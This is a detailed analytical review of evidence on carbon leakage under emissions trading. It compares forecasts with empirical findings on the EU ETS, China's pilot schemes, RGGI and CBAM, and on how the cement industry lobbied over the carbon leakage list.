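In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied how firms cut their emissions. They used government records to compare regulated French manufacturing firms with similar unregulated ones. They estimate that the EU ETS led regulated firms to cut their CO2 emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable contraction in economic activity. They found no evidence that firms had outsourced production to unregulated firms or markets.

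Mirova's *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, an asset manager's digest of the paper, reports that regulated firms' emissions fell by 14% in phase 1 and 16% in phase 2, while employment, value added and output held up. The data run from 1996, nine years before the system began, to 2012. Regulated firms did not import significantly more, which would have suggested that they were buying carbon-intensive parts from abroad, or switch to purchased electricity, which would have moved their emissions to power stations. They raised their capital investment by 8% to 11% and roughly doubled their spending on environmental equipment.

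These firms cut their emissions without producing less, so foreign producers had no lost output to replace. Colmer and colleagues explain the result with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost for energy-saving equipment that makes each unit cheaper to produce. Such a firm might even become more competitive. I find this study the most persuasive evidence against large short-term leakage from manufacturing, because it measures emissions, output and imports for the same firms.

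This study has limits too. It covers one country, whose electricity is unusually low in carbon, during a period when allowances were cheap and most factories received them free. Its estimates also changed between versions. In an earlier version, with almost 4,000 firms, emissions fell by 8–12%, and only after the pilot phase. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues relied on that version to argue that they lost little by starting their data in 2007, because the pilot phase had no effect on emissions. The published version estimates a 14% cut in the pilot phase, which weakens that argument. If firms responded in 2005 and 2006, some could also have moved emissions then, and the multinational data would not show it.

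### Investment abroad

Koch and Basse Mama (2019) looked for investment leakage among German multinationals, using data from 1999 to 2013 on their foreign direct investment (money spent building, buying or expanding businesses abroad).

Later authors summarise this study differently. Chen and colleagues count it as evidence of investment leakage. Kuusi and Wang report that the average effect was very small and not statistically significant, and that only a small number of firms had moved part of their production out of the EU ETS. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues add that the firms that moved were less capital-intensive, and so probably easier to relocate. These accounts are compatible, because the effect existed for a minority of firms. According to Kuusi and Wang, those firms were outside the energy-intensive sectors that the policy targets and did not emit much. The leakage debate is mostly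 about firms such as steelmakers, whose plants are harder to move.

Borghesi, Franco and Marin (2020) studied Italian manufacturers and found that the EU ETS had a weak effect on the number of new subsidiaries that regulated firms opened abroad. It had a larger effect on how much their foreign subsidiaries produced, especially in sectors that trade heavily. The second effect is closer to what forecasters worried about, since output from a foreign subsidiary can replace output at home. The study had no data on emissions by location, so it could not show that emissions moved with production.

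Two other studies in the 2026 review had similar findings. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022) found that investment leakage was small overall and occurred mainly in pollution-intensive industries. Chen, Zhang, Guo and Ji (2024) found that buyers in cross-border mergers and acquisitions avoided regions with emissions trading, particularly in carbon-intensive sectors.

### China's pilot schemes

Before China started a national carbon market, it ran regional pilots that required some firms to hold allowances but not similar firms elsewhere in the country. Chen and colleagues put the average price at about $5 a tonne, far below what forecasters had assumed for Europe, so one might have expected no leakage.

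China's pilot carbon markets provide some of the clearest evidence of leakage. Cui and co-authors (2023) and He and Chen (2023) both found that regulated firms shifted emissions to firms under the same ownership that the pilots did not cover. Yu and co-authors (2021) and Pan and Yu (2024) counted subsidiaries and found that the pilots pushed investment into unregulated parts of China and into other countries. The effects appeared within about three years. China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, made it cheaper and safer for Chinese firms to expand abroad. Yu and co-authors found that it helped investment leave China, though countries outside the programme attracted even more investment from regulated firms.

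Moving production to a sister firm in the next province is much easier than moving it across a border, so these results may apply more to regional schemes than to national ones. But Japan's regional schemes produced negative leakage. Sadayuki and Arimura (2021) found that firms under the Tokyo and Saitama trading systems also cut emissions at their unregulated facilities, presumably because a company that learns to save energy in one building applies the lesson in others.

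### Electricity trade in the United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power stations in a group of northeastern American states. Because states trade electricity across their borders, RGGI gave researchers a good chance to see whether generation would move to states without a carbon price.

Chen and colleagues report that power companies in the RGGI states tended to import electricity, mainly from efficient gas plants nearby, instead of improving their coal plants or switching to cleaner fuels. Three studies observed this shift from coal generation inside the region to gas generation outside it. Fell and Maniloff (2018) point out that the shift can cause leakage and still reduce total emissions, because gas plants emit much less CO2 than coal plants.

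The leakage rate is the replacement rate multiplied by the harm ratio. Suppose coal plants inside the region emit 1 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour and cut their output by 100 megawatt-hours. Gas plants outside emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour and supply 90 of the missing megawatt-hours. The replacement rate is 90% and the harm ratio is 0.4, so leakage is 36%. The policy keeps nearly two thirds of its benefit, although someone who looked only at the power flows would think it had almost completely failed.

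American gas prices were falling during the same years and would have displaced coal anyway, which complicates the estimates. Zhou and Huang (2021) tried to separate the two causes of the growth in gas's share of power generation, attributing 2.98% to RGGI and 5.17% to lower gas prices in the unregulated regions. Most researchers found that the policy somewhat increased coal power outside RGGI, but Chan and Morrow (2019) found no significant change.

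Forecasts and findings broadly agree for American electricity. Models had predicted leakage of more than 40%, and researchers who later examined actual power flows found that generation shifted in the predicted way. Chen and colleagues identify this as the area where the two kinds of study are most consistent. The studies agree more on direction and mechanism than on size, since the forecasts are leakage rates and the findings are changes in generation. Still, this is evidence against the idea that models always exaggerate. The models seem to have done reasonably well for a uniform product that moves freely between neighbouring states.

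### The pooled results

Chen and colleagues combined the estimates from the more reliable ex post studies into four averages. The table gives each average with its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| What the studies measured | Evidence | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
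|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 13 estimates, 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Transfers of emissions within firms | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade | 60 estimates, 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 25 estimates, 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the investment effect is statistically significant. The averages for trade and for transfers within firms are close to zero, with fairly narrow intervals. The average for electricity is larger, but results vary so much between studies that the interval just includes zero. When Chen and colleagues split electricity by fuel, they found a small but significant rise of 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) in coal generation outside the regulated area. Generation from other fuels, largely gas, rose by 0.39 (−0.05 to 0.83).

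None of these numbers is a leakage rate, so the 1.07 for investment doesn't mean that 107% of the emission cuts leaked away. According to the article, the trade effects were standardised as percentage changes, and 0.03 probably means about 3%, since Kuusi and Wang's coefficient of 0.115 for carbon content corresponds to a 12% rise. The article's main text doesn't state a unit for investment. Some of the underlying studies counted subsidiaries and others measured the value of investments, so 1.07 might mean that investment abroad roughly doubled, or something more like one extra subsidiary per firm.

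For this reason the rows can't be ranked by size. The table supports the claim that emissions trading has affected where firms invest, and gives less support for an effect on trade. Chen and colleagues conclude that investment is the main channel of leakage, but the table can't show that more emissions have moved through investment than through trade. This is partly because a new subsidiary abroad might be a cement works, which emits a lot, or a sales office, which emits little.

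Converting any of these effects into a leakage rate requires knowing, in tonnes, both the increase in emissions abroad and the cut at home. Suppose a region's imports embody 100 million tonnes of CO2 and its carbon price raises that by 3%, or 3 million tonnes. Leakage through imports is then 30% if the policy cut domestic emissions by 10 million tonnes, but 3% if it cut them by 100 million. The pooled trade effect is the same in both cases, so a small effect on imports can still mean a fairly high leakage rate if the domestic cut was also small.

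## Why do the forecasts and the findings differ?

The average forecast in the 2026 review put leakage at 27%, while the studies of trade in manufactured goods found almost none. Some forecasts about heavy industry were probably too high. But many of the highest forecasts are for a policy the EU has never run, and the later studies can't detect some of the leakage that models include, so a forecast and a finding can differ even when both are correct.

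### The auctions that never took place

Forecasters often assumed that factories would buy all their allowances. *Why Does Emissions Trading Under the EU ETS not Affect Firms' Competitiveness?* (Joltreau and Sommerfeld, 2016), a review of research on regulated firms, reports that governments auctioned about 0.13% of allowances in phase 1. Only four governments sold any, partly because European companies fiercely opposed auctions. National plans for phase 2 set aside about 3% for auction. In phase 3, the carbon leakage list still protected 154 of 258 manufacturing sectors, and those 154 produced between 85% and 95% of manufacturing emissions. No researcher has observed the EU's heavy industry paying for all its emissions.

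Many factories also received more allowances than they needed. In 2005 every sector except power and heat had a surplus. The carbon price still had some effect, since regulated plants cut their emissions by an estimated 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006.

Joltreau and Sommerfeld hesitate to credit free allowances for the lack of harm to firms. They accept the argument that free allowances should not matter this much if firms count the money they could make by selling them, and they knew of no ex post study showing that firms performed better with free allowances than with auctions.

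The argument does not hold when allowances depend on output, as in the low-leakage version of Demailly and Quirion's cement model. The rules in phases 1 and 2 were closer to the model's grandfathering version, although in most countries a plant that closed lost its future allowances. Since 2013 the rules have moved towards output-based allocation.

### An example in which both are right

Suppose that a region's cement plants make 100 million tonnes a year and importers supply another 5 million. The domestic plants emit 0.70 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement. A carbon price of €20 per tonne of CO2 leads them to burn cleaner fuel, which lowers their emissions to 0.65 tonnes per tonne of cement at negligible cost. Each €1 that the policy adds to the cost of a tonne of cement reduces domestic plants' sales by 0.5 million tonnes. Foreign plants, which emit 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement,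 gain 0.3 million tonnes of those sales.

With full auctioning, a plant pays for all 0.65 tonnes of CO2 it emits per tonne of cement, which comes to €13. With free allowances tied to output, it receives 0.60 allowances for each tonne of cement it makes and pays only for the remaining 0.05, or €1.

| | Full auctioning | Free allowances tied to output |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost per tonne of cement | €13 | €1 |
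| Change in domestic output | −6.5 Mt | −0.5 Mt |
| Imports | 5 Mt → 8.9 Mt | 5 Mt → 5.3 Mt |
| Change in domestic emissions | −9.2 Mt CO2 | −5.3 Mt CO2 |
| Change in foreign emissions | +3.5 Mt CO2 | +0.3 Mt CO2 |
| Leakage rate | 38% | 5% |

An economist's forecast of 38% for full auctioning would still be right if the government then gave out free allowances, but a statistician would be looking for a 6% rise in imports. A building boom or a change in shipping costs could easily hide a rise that small, so the statistician might correctly report no significant effect.

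Her result would also be a poor test of the forecast. If buyers were twice as sensitive to cost, imports under free allowances would rise by 12% instead of 6%, and both increases might be too small to detect. Under full auctioning, the same change would raise leakage from 38% to 52%. Data from a period of free allocation can't easily distinguish between the 38% and 52% forecasts, or between either of them and a much lower one.

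### Who paid the carbon cost

Joltreau and Sommerfeld give two other reasons why the EU ETS did little harm to firms. Some firms passed the cost on to customers, and energy is a small part of most manufacturers' budgets.

The best evidence of firms passing on costs comes from electricity. One study in their review found that power companies' material costs per unit of output rose by 5% in phase 1 and 8% in phase 2, while their revenue rose by 30%. They could charge customers for allowances that they had mostly received free. This doesn't explain why steel imports did not rise, because power companies face little competition from outside Europe, while a steelmaker that raises its prices gives its customers a reason to buy foreign steel.

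If cement and steel producers raised their prices and kept their customers, foreign goods compete less closely with European ones than some modellers assumed. That would be a forecasting error in, for instance, the Vivid Economics forecasts, which assumed that foreign and European goods were perfect substitutes and that margins were thin. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, describe cement and chemicals as concentrated industries with substantial markups, which leave firms room to absorb a carbon cost.

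A small cost share can explain why there was little leakage in, say, furniture or machinery, but it can't be the whole explanation for steel. *Environmental Ambition and Economic Protectionism* (Park, Rausch and Karplus, 2026), a modelling study of the steel industry, estimates that blast-furnace steel emits about 2.36 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. At the average 2025 allowance price of €74, a steelmaker that bought every allowance would pay about €175 per tonne of steel. *Europe's steel industry faces its 2026 reckoning with CBAM* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that many importers were offering steel at about €600 to €620 a tonne in January 2026, including the border charge. The full carbon cost would be more than a quarter of that price. If the steelmaker received 90% of its allowances free, it would pay about €17. Carbon has therefore been a small cost for steelmakers largely because they have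 received free allowances.

### Fuel prices

Models of the whole economy include leakage through cheaper fuel. The firm-level studies can't detect it because they compare regulated firms with unregulated ones, and if fuel gets cheaper for both groups, the effect cancels out.

Trade data don't help much either, because the extra fuel use is spread over the whole world. If a carbon price cuts European emissions by 100 million tonnes and cheaper fuel leads other countries to emit 10 million tonnes more, the leakage rate is 10%. But the rest of the world emits more than 30 billion tonnes a year, so its emissions rise by about 0.03%, far less than they vary from year to year for other reasons.

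A finding of no leakage in trade therefore can neither confirm nor refute a forecast in which most leakage comes through fuel prices. Chen and colleagues quote Caron's point that ex post studies cannot estimate leakage for a whole economy.

### Short studies and small samples

Most ex post studies cover the first three phases, and the pooled estimate for trade uses so few of them that it could miss a moderate effect.

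Crude methods don't fully explain why later studies didn't find the forecast leakage. In Demailly and Quirion's first cement forecast, imports quadrupled as a share of European consumption, a change that should be detectable even in a crude study. Researchers using similar methods have also found harm from environmental rules. Joltreau and Sommerfeld cite studies of the US Clean Air Act that found losses of jobs and output in polluting industries and fewer new plants, though newer statistical methods generally show much weaker effects. The EU ETS probably had a smaller effect on industry than the Clean Air Act did, at least while allowances were cheap.

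Time is a bigger problem than sample size. If a company decides not to replace a furnace, the decision won't affect imports until the old furnace closes, so a study that relates this year's imports to this year's carbon price will miss it.

### What the models left out

Modellers' omissions also bias forecasts, some upward and some downward. Most models ignore transport costs, according to Chen and colleagues, and many ignore the spread of cleaner technology. Both omissions tend to make forecasts too high. Caron argues that cross-border trade costs are generally large compared with the differences in energy prices that climate policy creates, which would explain why modest carbon prices shifted so little trade.

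Most models rule out investment leakage, so it makes little sense to say that their forecasts of it were too high.

Models and trade studies may also miss leakage within supply chains. Park and colleagues note that studies of the first years of carbon pricing found little relocation, while more recent firm-level studies suggest that companies have moved some carbon-intensive steps abroad. To explain the difference, they give the example of a steelmaker that could shut its blast furnace, import pig iron (the carbon-intensive intermediate product) and go on making steel in Europe. Its steel output and the EU's imports of finished steel might not change, but most of the emissions would have moved abroad.

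Newer trade studies also report more leakage than early ones. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD paper on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, finds that the emissions embodied in a country's imports rise when it tightens its climate policy. Carbon taxes and emissions trading drive the effect by increasing both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity. Subsidies for clean technology tend to have the opposite effect.

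### Energy prices as a substitute for carbon prices

Carbon prices were low and firms were heavily shielded from them, so IMF economists Misch and Wingender (2021) studied energy prices, which varied more. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* uses the prices paid by 21 sectors in 38 countries between 2005 and 2015, which differ mainly because of taxes. In 2015 energy cost an average of $677 per tonne of oil equivalent in Sweden and $275 in the United States. For oil, a carbon price of $130 per tonne of CO2 would create about the same gap.

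The study controlled for anything that affected a whole country or a whole sector in a given year, and for any permanent feature of a sector in a country. The remaining variation in energy prices came mostly from changes in energy taxes, which affect sectors differently depending on the fuels they use. When a sector's energy price rose by 1%, its emissions fell by about 0.52% and the carbon in its exports fell by about 0.32%. The carbon in imports rose by 0.02%, which was not statistically significant.

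Their leakage formula adds the carbon that a country stops exporting to the extra carbon it imports, and divides the total by its domestic cut:

leakage rate = (fall in exported carbon + rise in imported carbon) ÷ fall in domestic emissions

In Britain and 14 EU members combined, the sectors studied emitted about 1,384 million tonnes domestically, while exports contained 298 million tonnes of carbon and imports 790 million. A 1% rise in energy prices would cut domestic emissions by 7.2 million tonnes and exported carbon by 0.96 million, and would add 0.12 million tonnes of imported carbon. Leakage is the sum of the two trade changes, 1.08 million tonnes, or 15% of the domestic cut.

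Average leakage for individual countries acting alone was 25%, ranging from 7% for the United States to more than 40% for small, open economies such as Luxembourg. Large economies leak less because their trade is small relative to their domestic emissions.

This is probably the nearest thing to a test of full auctioning, because a firm pays an energy tax on each unit it uses and receives no allowances in return. It suggests that the forecasts for whole economies were about right. But the European figure would rise from 15% to about 25% if the formula used the separate responses that Misch and Wingender estimated for European countries, although most of the differences between Europe and the rest were not statistically significant. They left out the effect of lower world fuel prices, which would raise leakage, and the spread of new technology, which would lower it. They also assumed that firms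 respond to an energy tax as they would to a carbon price, and that the effects of price rises stay proportionate even when the rises are large.

### The test since 2021

Low prices became a much weaker explanation after 2020. In *Why does emissions trading under the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) not affect firms' competitiveness?*, an updated version of their review, Joltreau and Sommerfeld (2019) expected no harm to competitiveness through 2030, partly because they thought the surplus of allowances would remain substantial. Two years later the allowance price passed €80. Their premise about cheap allowances was wrong, though their conclusion may still be right. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, similarly argued that the findings of limited leakage were based on market conditions that the EU's newer climate laws would change.

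EU steel output fell from 160 million tonnes in 2017 to 129 million in 2024, according to *Why Slower Decarbonisation Would Not Fix Europe’s Steel Problems* (Raimondi, 2026). The EU became a net importer, with a trade deficit of 10 million tonnes in 2024, and its mills now run at about 65% of capacity. If trade was balanced in 2017, growth in net imports would account for about a third of the lost output, and lower European demand for the rest. If the EU had a surplus in 2017, net imports would account for a larger share.

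The carbon price rose during the same period, but so did other pressures on European steelmakers. Raimondi emphasises high energy prices and excess capacity abroad, and notes that the EU ETS accounts for a small share of production costs. He cites an OECD forecast that world overcapacity will reach 721 million tonnes by 2027, more than five times what the EU produces. That spare capacity makes it easier for foreign mills to replace European steel, whatever the reason European mills cut production.

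Burning a megawatt-hour of gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so an €80 carbon price adds about €16 to its cost, even for a plant with no free allowances. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, European gas cost more than €100 a megawatt-hour for much of the year, compared with around €20 before the crisis. Fertiliser makers use gas as both a fuel and a raw material, so the energy crisis raised their costs several times more than the carbon price could have. Any production that moved abroad is evidence that a large cost increase can move production, but not that the carbon price did so.

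Steel offers another possible test because its two main production methods depend on different inputs. Making steel from scrap in an electric furnace can emit as little as 0.3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel when the electricity is clean, compared with about 2.4 tonnes for a blast furnace. Germany makes more than 70% of its steel from blast furnaces, and Italy makes about 89% from scrap. A high carbon price should therefore hurt German mills more, and expensive electricity should hurt Italian mills more. Comparing the two countries would not fully separate these effects, because power companies pass some of their carbon costs on in electricity prices, but it would be more informative than a single output figure for the whole EU.

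The evidence on investment is also ambiguous. S&P Global reports that companies have put most low-carbon steel projects in Europe on hold because of high costs and doubtful commercial prospects, and Raimondi blames weak demand for green steel. A cancelled plant in Germany counts as investment leakage only if the carbon price caused the cancellation and someone built a plant elsewhere as a result. The postponed projects were meant to reduce emissions, and a higher carbon price would make them more profitable.

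The evidence is thinner for cement and aluminium, and none of these output or trade figures is a leakage rate. To calculate one, researchers would have to estimate what European factories would have produced during the energy crisis without a carbon price.

### The border charge

According to Neder's *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), CBAM, the EU's charge on imports, has been fully in force since January 2026. Importers must surrender certificates priced in line with EU allowances, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Those who bring in less than 50 tonnes are exempt.

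The cuts in free allowances should eventually show whether those allowances were holding leakage down, but 2026 is too early to tell. Free allocation for the covered products falls by 2.5% in 2026, 5% in 2027 and nearly 50% by 2030. At €74 an allowance, the 2026 cut costs a blast furnace that used to receive all its allowances free about €4 per tonne of steel. A 50% cut would cost it about €87 per tonne.

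Early trade figures are of little use for measuring leakage. The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits* (2026) reports the European Commission's count of about 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods declared in the first six days of January. Iron and steel made up 98%, fertilisers 1.2%, cement 0.5% and aluminium 0.3%. Importers had a reason to bring goods in before the charge began, so low volumes in January may partly reflect high volumes in December.

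Later reports suggest that the charge is affecting trade, but they come from people in the business. In Silva (2026), *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, a consultant at the accounting firm EY says that border charges are already changing steel flows. Das (2026), *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, reports added costs and weaker European demand for small Indian steel exporters. If imports fall, the charge may not be the only reason, because the EU has also been tightening its limits on tariff-free steel imports. S&P Global reported in January that the proposed replacement for these limits would cut the quotas significantly and double the duty on steel above them to 50%.

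Importers also had little time to prepare. According to S&P Global's *European steel sector reels from carbon border tax hit* (2026), the Commission published more than 1,600 pages of calculation factors in December 2025, and the trade association Eurometal did not expect the firms that check emissions data to be accredited until July. Within two weeks of the charge taking effect, the EU's trade commissioner suggested he might suspend it for fertilisers. A company that expects an exemption may not change its suppliers, so the first year's data could understate the effect of a lasting charge.

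Park and colleagues forecast that a border charge like the EU's would leave some leakage. Their model covers about 300 steel mills and lets exporters choose which mill supplies which market. In the model, the leakage rate is 16% when the EU cuts its domestic steel emissions by 30%. The rate is 36% if the charge applies only to emissions above a benchmark, as in some American proposals, partly because pig iron then enters the EU at a low charge.

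Some of this leakage would be hard to see in trade statistics. A foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send its clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. The carbon in Europe's imports falls, but both mills emit as much as before. Future researchers who measure only the carbon in imports could mistake this for a success.

The charge doesn't cover exports. The Brussels think tank Bruegel notes that EU producers will still compete abroad with goods that carry no carbon price, while losing the free allowances that used to offset their own costs. Leakage therefore seems most likely to appear in exports as free allocation ends. Bruegel also expects uncertainty about the charge to keep up pressure to continue free allocation.

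### How much of the gap is forecasting error?

The forecasts for whole economies may have been fairly accurate. General equilibrium models typically forecast leakage of 5% to 15%, while Caron's combined range is 10% to 30% and the energy-price method gives 15% to 25% for Europe. The energy-price method leaves out the fuel-price channel, which the models include, so the models' forecasts may even have been slightly low.

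Forecasts for individual industries are harder to judge. Demailly and Quirion's second cement model gave 50% leakage if free allowances were a fixed gift and 9% if they depended on current output. If cement companies in phases 1 and 2 behaved as though their future allowances depended on current output, the allocation rule accounts for 41 of the 50 percentage points between the higher forecast and a finding of zero, and at most about a fifth of the gap is error. If they treated the allowances as a fixed gift, the 50% forecast was roughly for the policy that was actually in place, apart from the lower carbon price after 2008, and most of the gap is error. Nobody has established which is closer to the truth, so any single percentage for the share of error would be a guess.

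The forecasts that assumed full auctioning, including the 111% for fertilisers, remain untested. They assumed that factories pay for every tonne they emit while importers pay nothing. Free allowances are due to end in 2034, or in 2038 if the Commission's proposal passes, and by then importers of the covered goods should be paying too. The closest test will then be how many foreign customers European producers lose.

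## What did industry say would happen, and what did it gain?

The most alarming forecasts about full auctioning came from industry. In 2008, while EU governments and the European Parliament were negotiating the rules for phase 3, the European Commission wanted factories to buy all their allowances by 2020. Cement companies warned that full auctioning would end most cement production in Europe. Lawmakers kept auctioning as the default but exempted the sectors on the carbon leakage list, including cement.

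### The cement forecasts

Cembureau, the European cement association, asked the Boston Consulting Group to study the Commission's plan, according to *Carbon leakage*, a trade-press notice from CPI Worldwide. The industry news site CemNet reported the study's forecast that about 80% of the EU's clinker production would move abroad if no allowances were free and they cost €25, the price at the time. Above €35, also with no free allowances, every European plant that makes its own clinker would close.

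Cembureau's chief executive, Jean-Marie Chandelle, repeated the €35 warning at a press conference shortly before the Parliament's vote in December 2008. He put the loss at 40,000 direct jobs and €4.2 billion of value added a year, according to Construction Briefing's *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans* (2008). He also argued that replacing European cement with imports would raise global emissions because European plants were the cleanest. In this report's terms, he was claiming a replacement rate close to 100% and a harm ratio above 1, so leakage would exceed 100%.

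National associations made similar claims. McKinsey, working for two German cement associations, forecast that with full auctioning by 2020, imports would replace at least half of German clinker production, according to CPI Worldwide's *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off*. The British Cement Association said the plan would eliminate more than 6,000 jobs. HeidelbergCement, which had 36 cement plants in the EU, cited both consultancies and put its own extra costs at up to €920 million a year. Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008) reported the company saying it could make up for closing its German plants, for example, by building two new ones.

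The table sets these forecasts beside others that industry did not commission.

| Forecast | Carbon price | Allocation | Predicted loss of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, for Cembureau | €25 | No free allowances | About 80% of EU clinker |
| Cembureau, citing the same study | Above €35 | Full auctioning | All integrated EU plants |
| McKinsey, for German cement associations | Not stated in the summary | Full auctioning by 2020 | At least half of German clinker |
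| Demailly and Quirion (2006) | €20 | Free, but unrelated to current output | 15% of EU cement |
| Vivid Economics (2014), for the British government | €15 | No free allowances | About half of British cement |

Demailly and Quirion's forecast can be compared with BCG's because each extra tonne of cement has the same carbon cost whether allowances are grandfathered or auctioned. BCG assumed a carbon price a quarter higher than theirs but predicted a loss about five times as large.

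That difference does not prove an error. In Demailly and Quirion's other cement model, a carbon price of €15 was too low to pay for new foreign plants, but production could move quickly if a somewhat higher price were enough. Vivid Economics, which assumed perfect substitutes, also forecast heavy losses at a lower price.

The industry's public statements seem to rest on a simpler comparison of costs. Chandelle said that assessing the risk required the view "of a good, reasonable businessman looking at the future". CemNet's *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (2008) reported that BCG described the British industry as at risk of offshoring because importing cement would become cheaper. But a price advantage doesn't by itself give importers the ships, port terminals and spare kilns they would need to replace most of a continent's production.

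Staff at the European Commission had reached a very different view a year earlier. In *Imposing a unilateral carbon constraint on European energy-intensive industries*, Bergmann, Schmitz and colleagues (2007) calculated how much the price of each product would have to rise to keep profit per unit unchanged. At €20 a tonne of CO2, most of the products needed increases of 0.1% to 5%. Cement was very carbon-intensive, but they judged it "relatively little exposed to international competition". They also noted that a few large firms, often located near their customers, dominate most of these industries, which makes it harder for newcomers to take the market.

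They used only data that others could check and left out anything companies had supplied in confidence. The data were too limited to estimate how buyers respond to price, so their method could not produce a forecast to compare directly with BCG's 80%. They also worked for the institution proposing the policy, although they published in their own names.

### What happened to cement

European cement production fell sharply after 2008, mainly because construction collapsed. Cembureau itself later blamed weak demand on a seven-year recession in the building industry. Imports did not surge the way BCG had described. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier found that the carbon price had no significant effect on the EU's net cement imports up to 2012.

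The carbon price has since risen far above the level at which Cembureau expected the industry to disappear, and Europe still makes cement. But its producers never had to buy all their allowances, which was the forecast's main condition. A plant that emits 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement and receives 90% of its allowances free would pay about €5 per tonne of cement at €74, the average allowance price in 2025. In BCG's scenario, with a price of €25 and no free allowances, the same plant would pay €17.50.

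### How cement got onto the list

Before the 2008 vote, Cembureau asked lawmakers to recognise cement as vulnerable and to write the criteria into the directive that governs the EU ETS. Lawmakers included thresholds for carbon cost and trade intensity, and officials then had to decide how to calculate the two figures.

de Bruyn, Nelissen and Koopman (2013), in *Carbon leakage and the future of the EU ETS market*, reconstructed the calculation. For carbon costs, the officials used:

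carbon cost = (75% of direct emissions + emissions from electricity used) × €30 ÷ gross value added

The 75% was the share of direct emissions for which they expected firms to need to buy allowances. Trade intensity was:

trade intensity = (exports to non-EU countries + imports from them) ÷ (EU turnover + those imports)

Suppose a sector emits 1 million tonnes of CO2, uses hardly any electricity and has a value added of €60 million. At €30 an allowance, its carbon cost is €22.5 million, or 37.5% of value added. That is above the 30% threshold, so the sector qualifies even without any foreign trade. If officials assume a price of €16.50, the figure falls to about 21% and the sector no longer qualifies on cost alone. It needs an assumed price of at least €24 to do so.

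De Bruyn and colleagues broke down the 154 listed sectors by the criterion that each one met.

| Reason for listing | Sectors | Share of industrial emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cost above 5% and trade intensity above 10% | 13 | 36% |
| Carbon cost above 30% | 2 | 29% |
| Trade intensity above 30% | 133 | 26% |
| Case-by-case assessment | 6 | 2% |

Most listed sectors qualified through trade alone, so they would have received protection even if carbon had cost them almost nothing. Only cement and lime qualified on carbon cost alone. Cement accounted for a quarter of industrial emissions but apparently traded too little with the rest of the world to meet even the 10% trade threshold.

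This fits the Commission staff's view that foreign competition hardly affected cement. But the industry had a reasonable reply. The trade figures cover 2005 to 2007, when European plants paid little for carbon, and a cost of €17.50 per tonne of cement could have drawn in imports that were not worth shipping before. Past trade therefore can't show how much cement production would move abroad at a high carbon price.

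### The €30 assumption

Officials used €30 because the directive told them to use the price in the Commission's 2008 impact assessment of its climate plans. By January 2013 an allowance cost less than €3.

De Bruyn and colleagues at the Dutch consultancy CE Delft repeated the 2009 calculation with the same emissions and economic data but different assumptions. They lowered the carbon price to €12, the most they thought likely by 2020. They assumed that 20% of emissions in exposed sectors would exceed the benchmarks, compared with the officials' 60%. They also stopped counting trade with countries that had joined the EU ETS or planned to link their own carbon markets to it, such as Norway, Switzerland and Australia.

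With these changes, the list covered 33% of sectors instead of 60%, and 10% of industrial emissions instead of 95%. Cement, steel, oil refining and paper dropped off it. They would still have received some free allowances, but a smaller share each year.

The European Climate Foundation, which funds work supporting stronger climate policy, paid for the study. All three changes shortened the list, and some of them look worse in hindsight. Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014, before the link could start, and the EU price was above €20 by 2019, closer to the officials' €30 than to CE Delft's €12. But the price stayed below €10 until 2018, so for most of phase 3 the €30 assumption greatly overstated European industry's carbon costs.

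Sandbag's *Emergency Briefing objecting to the 2015-19 carbon leakage list* complained that the Commission had kept its €30 price assumption when allowances were selling for about €6. Another campaign group, Carbon Market Watch, reported in *Myths and realities around carbon leakage in Europe* that an unpublished impact assessment had recommended €16.50, which would have cut free allowances to industry by about a quarter and ended full free allocation for cement. At €10, free allowances would have fallen by more than two thirds, and steel would have lost full protection too.

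Both groups estimated that keeping the €30 price would cost governments about €5 billion in auction revenue. Both campaign for a stricter carbon market, and the €16.50 claim relies on Carbon Market Watch's account of a document that the Commission had not released. The Commission also had a legal reason to keep the €30 price, because the directive instructed it to use the 2008 price. Members of the Parliament's environment committee considered objecting, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 October 2014* (2014) set the list for 2015 to 2019.

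### Windfall profits

In this debate, a windfall profit is money that a company makes because it receives allowances free. A plant that cuts production in a recession can sell the allowances it no longer needs. Until 2020, companies could also surrender cheap international credits in place of allowances and sell the allowances they saved. Finally, a company can raise its prices as though it had paid for its free allowances, and this profit is the hardest of the three to measure.

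Suppose a cement plant makes 1,000 tonnes and receives 700 free allowances, worth €17,500 at €25 each. If it raises its price by €10 a tonne and keeps its customers, it earns an extra €10,000 by charging them for allowances it got free. If importers keep selling at the old price, it can't raise its own without losing sales, so it earns nothing extra.

Companies need free allowances to protect them from leakage only if they can't pass on their carbon costs without losing customers. Otherwise, the allowances are largely a gift. CemNet's *European cement industry carbon costs cannot be passed onto customers* reported that Cembureau had commissioned a study from the accounting firm PwC and said the results showed that cement makers could not pass on their carbon costs. But De Bruyn and colleagues cited several studies that found carbon costs in the prices of many industrial products, even when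 firms had received their allowances free.

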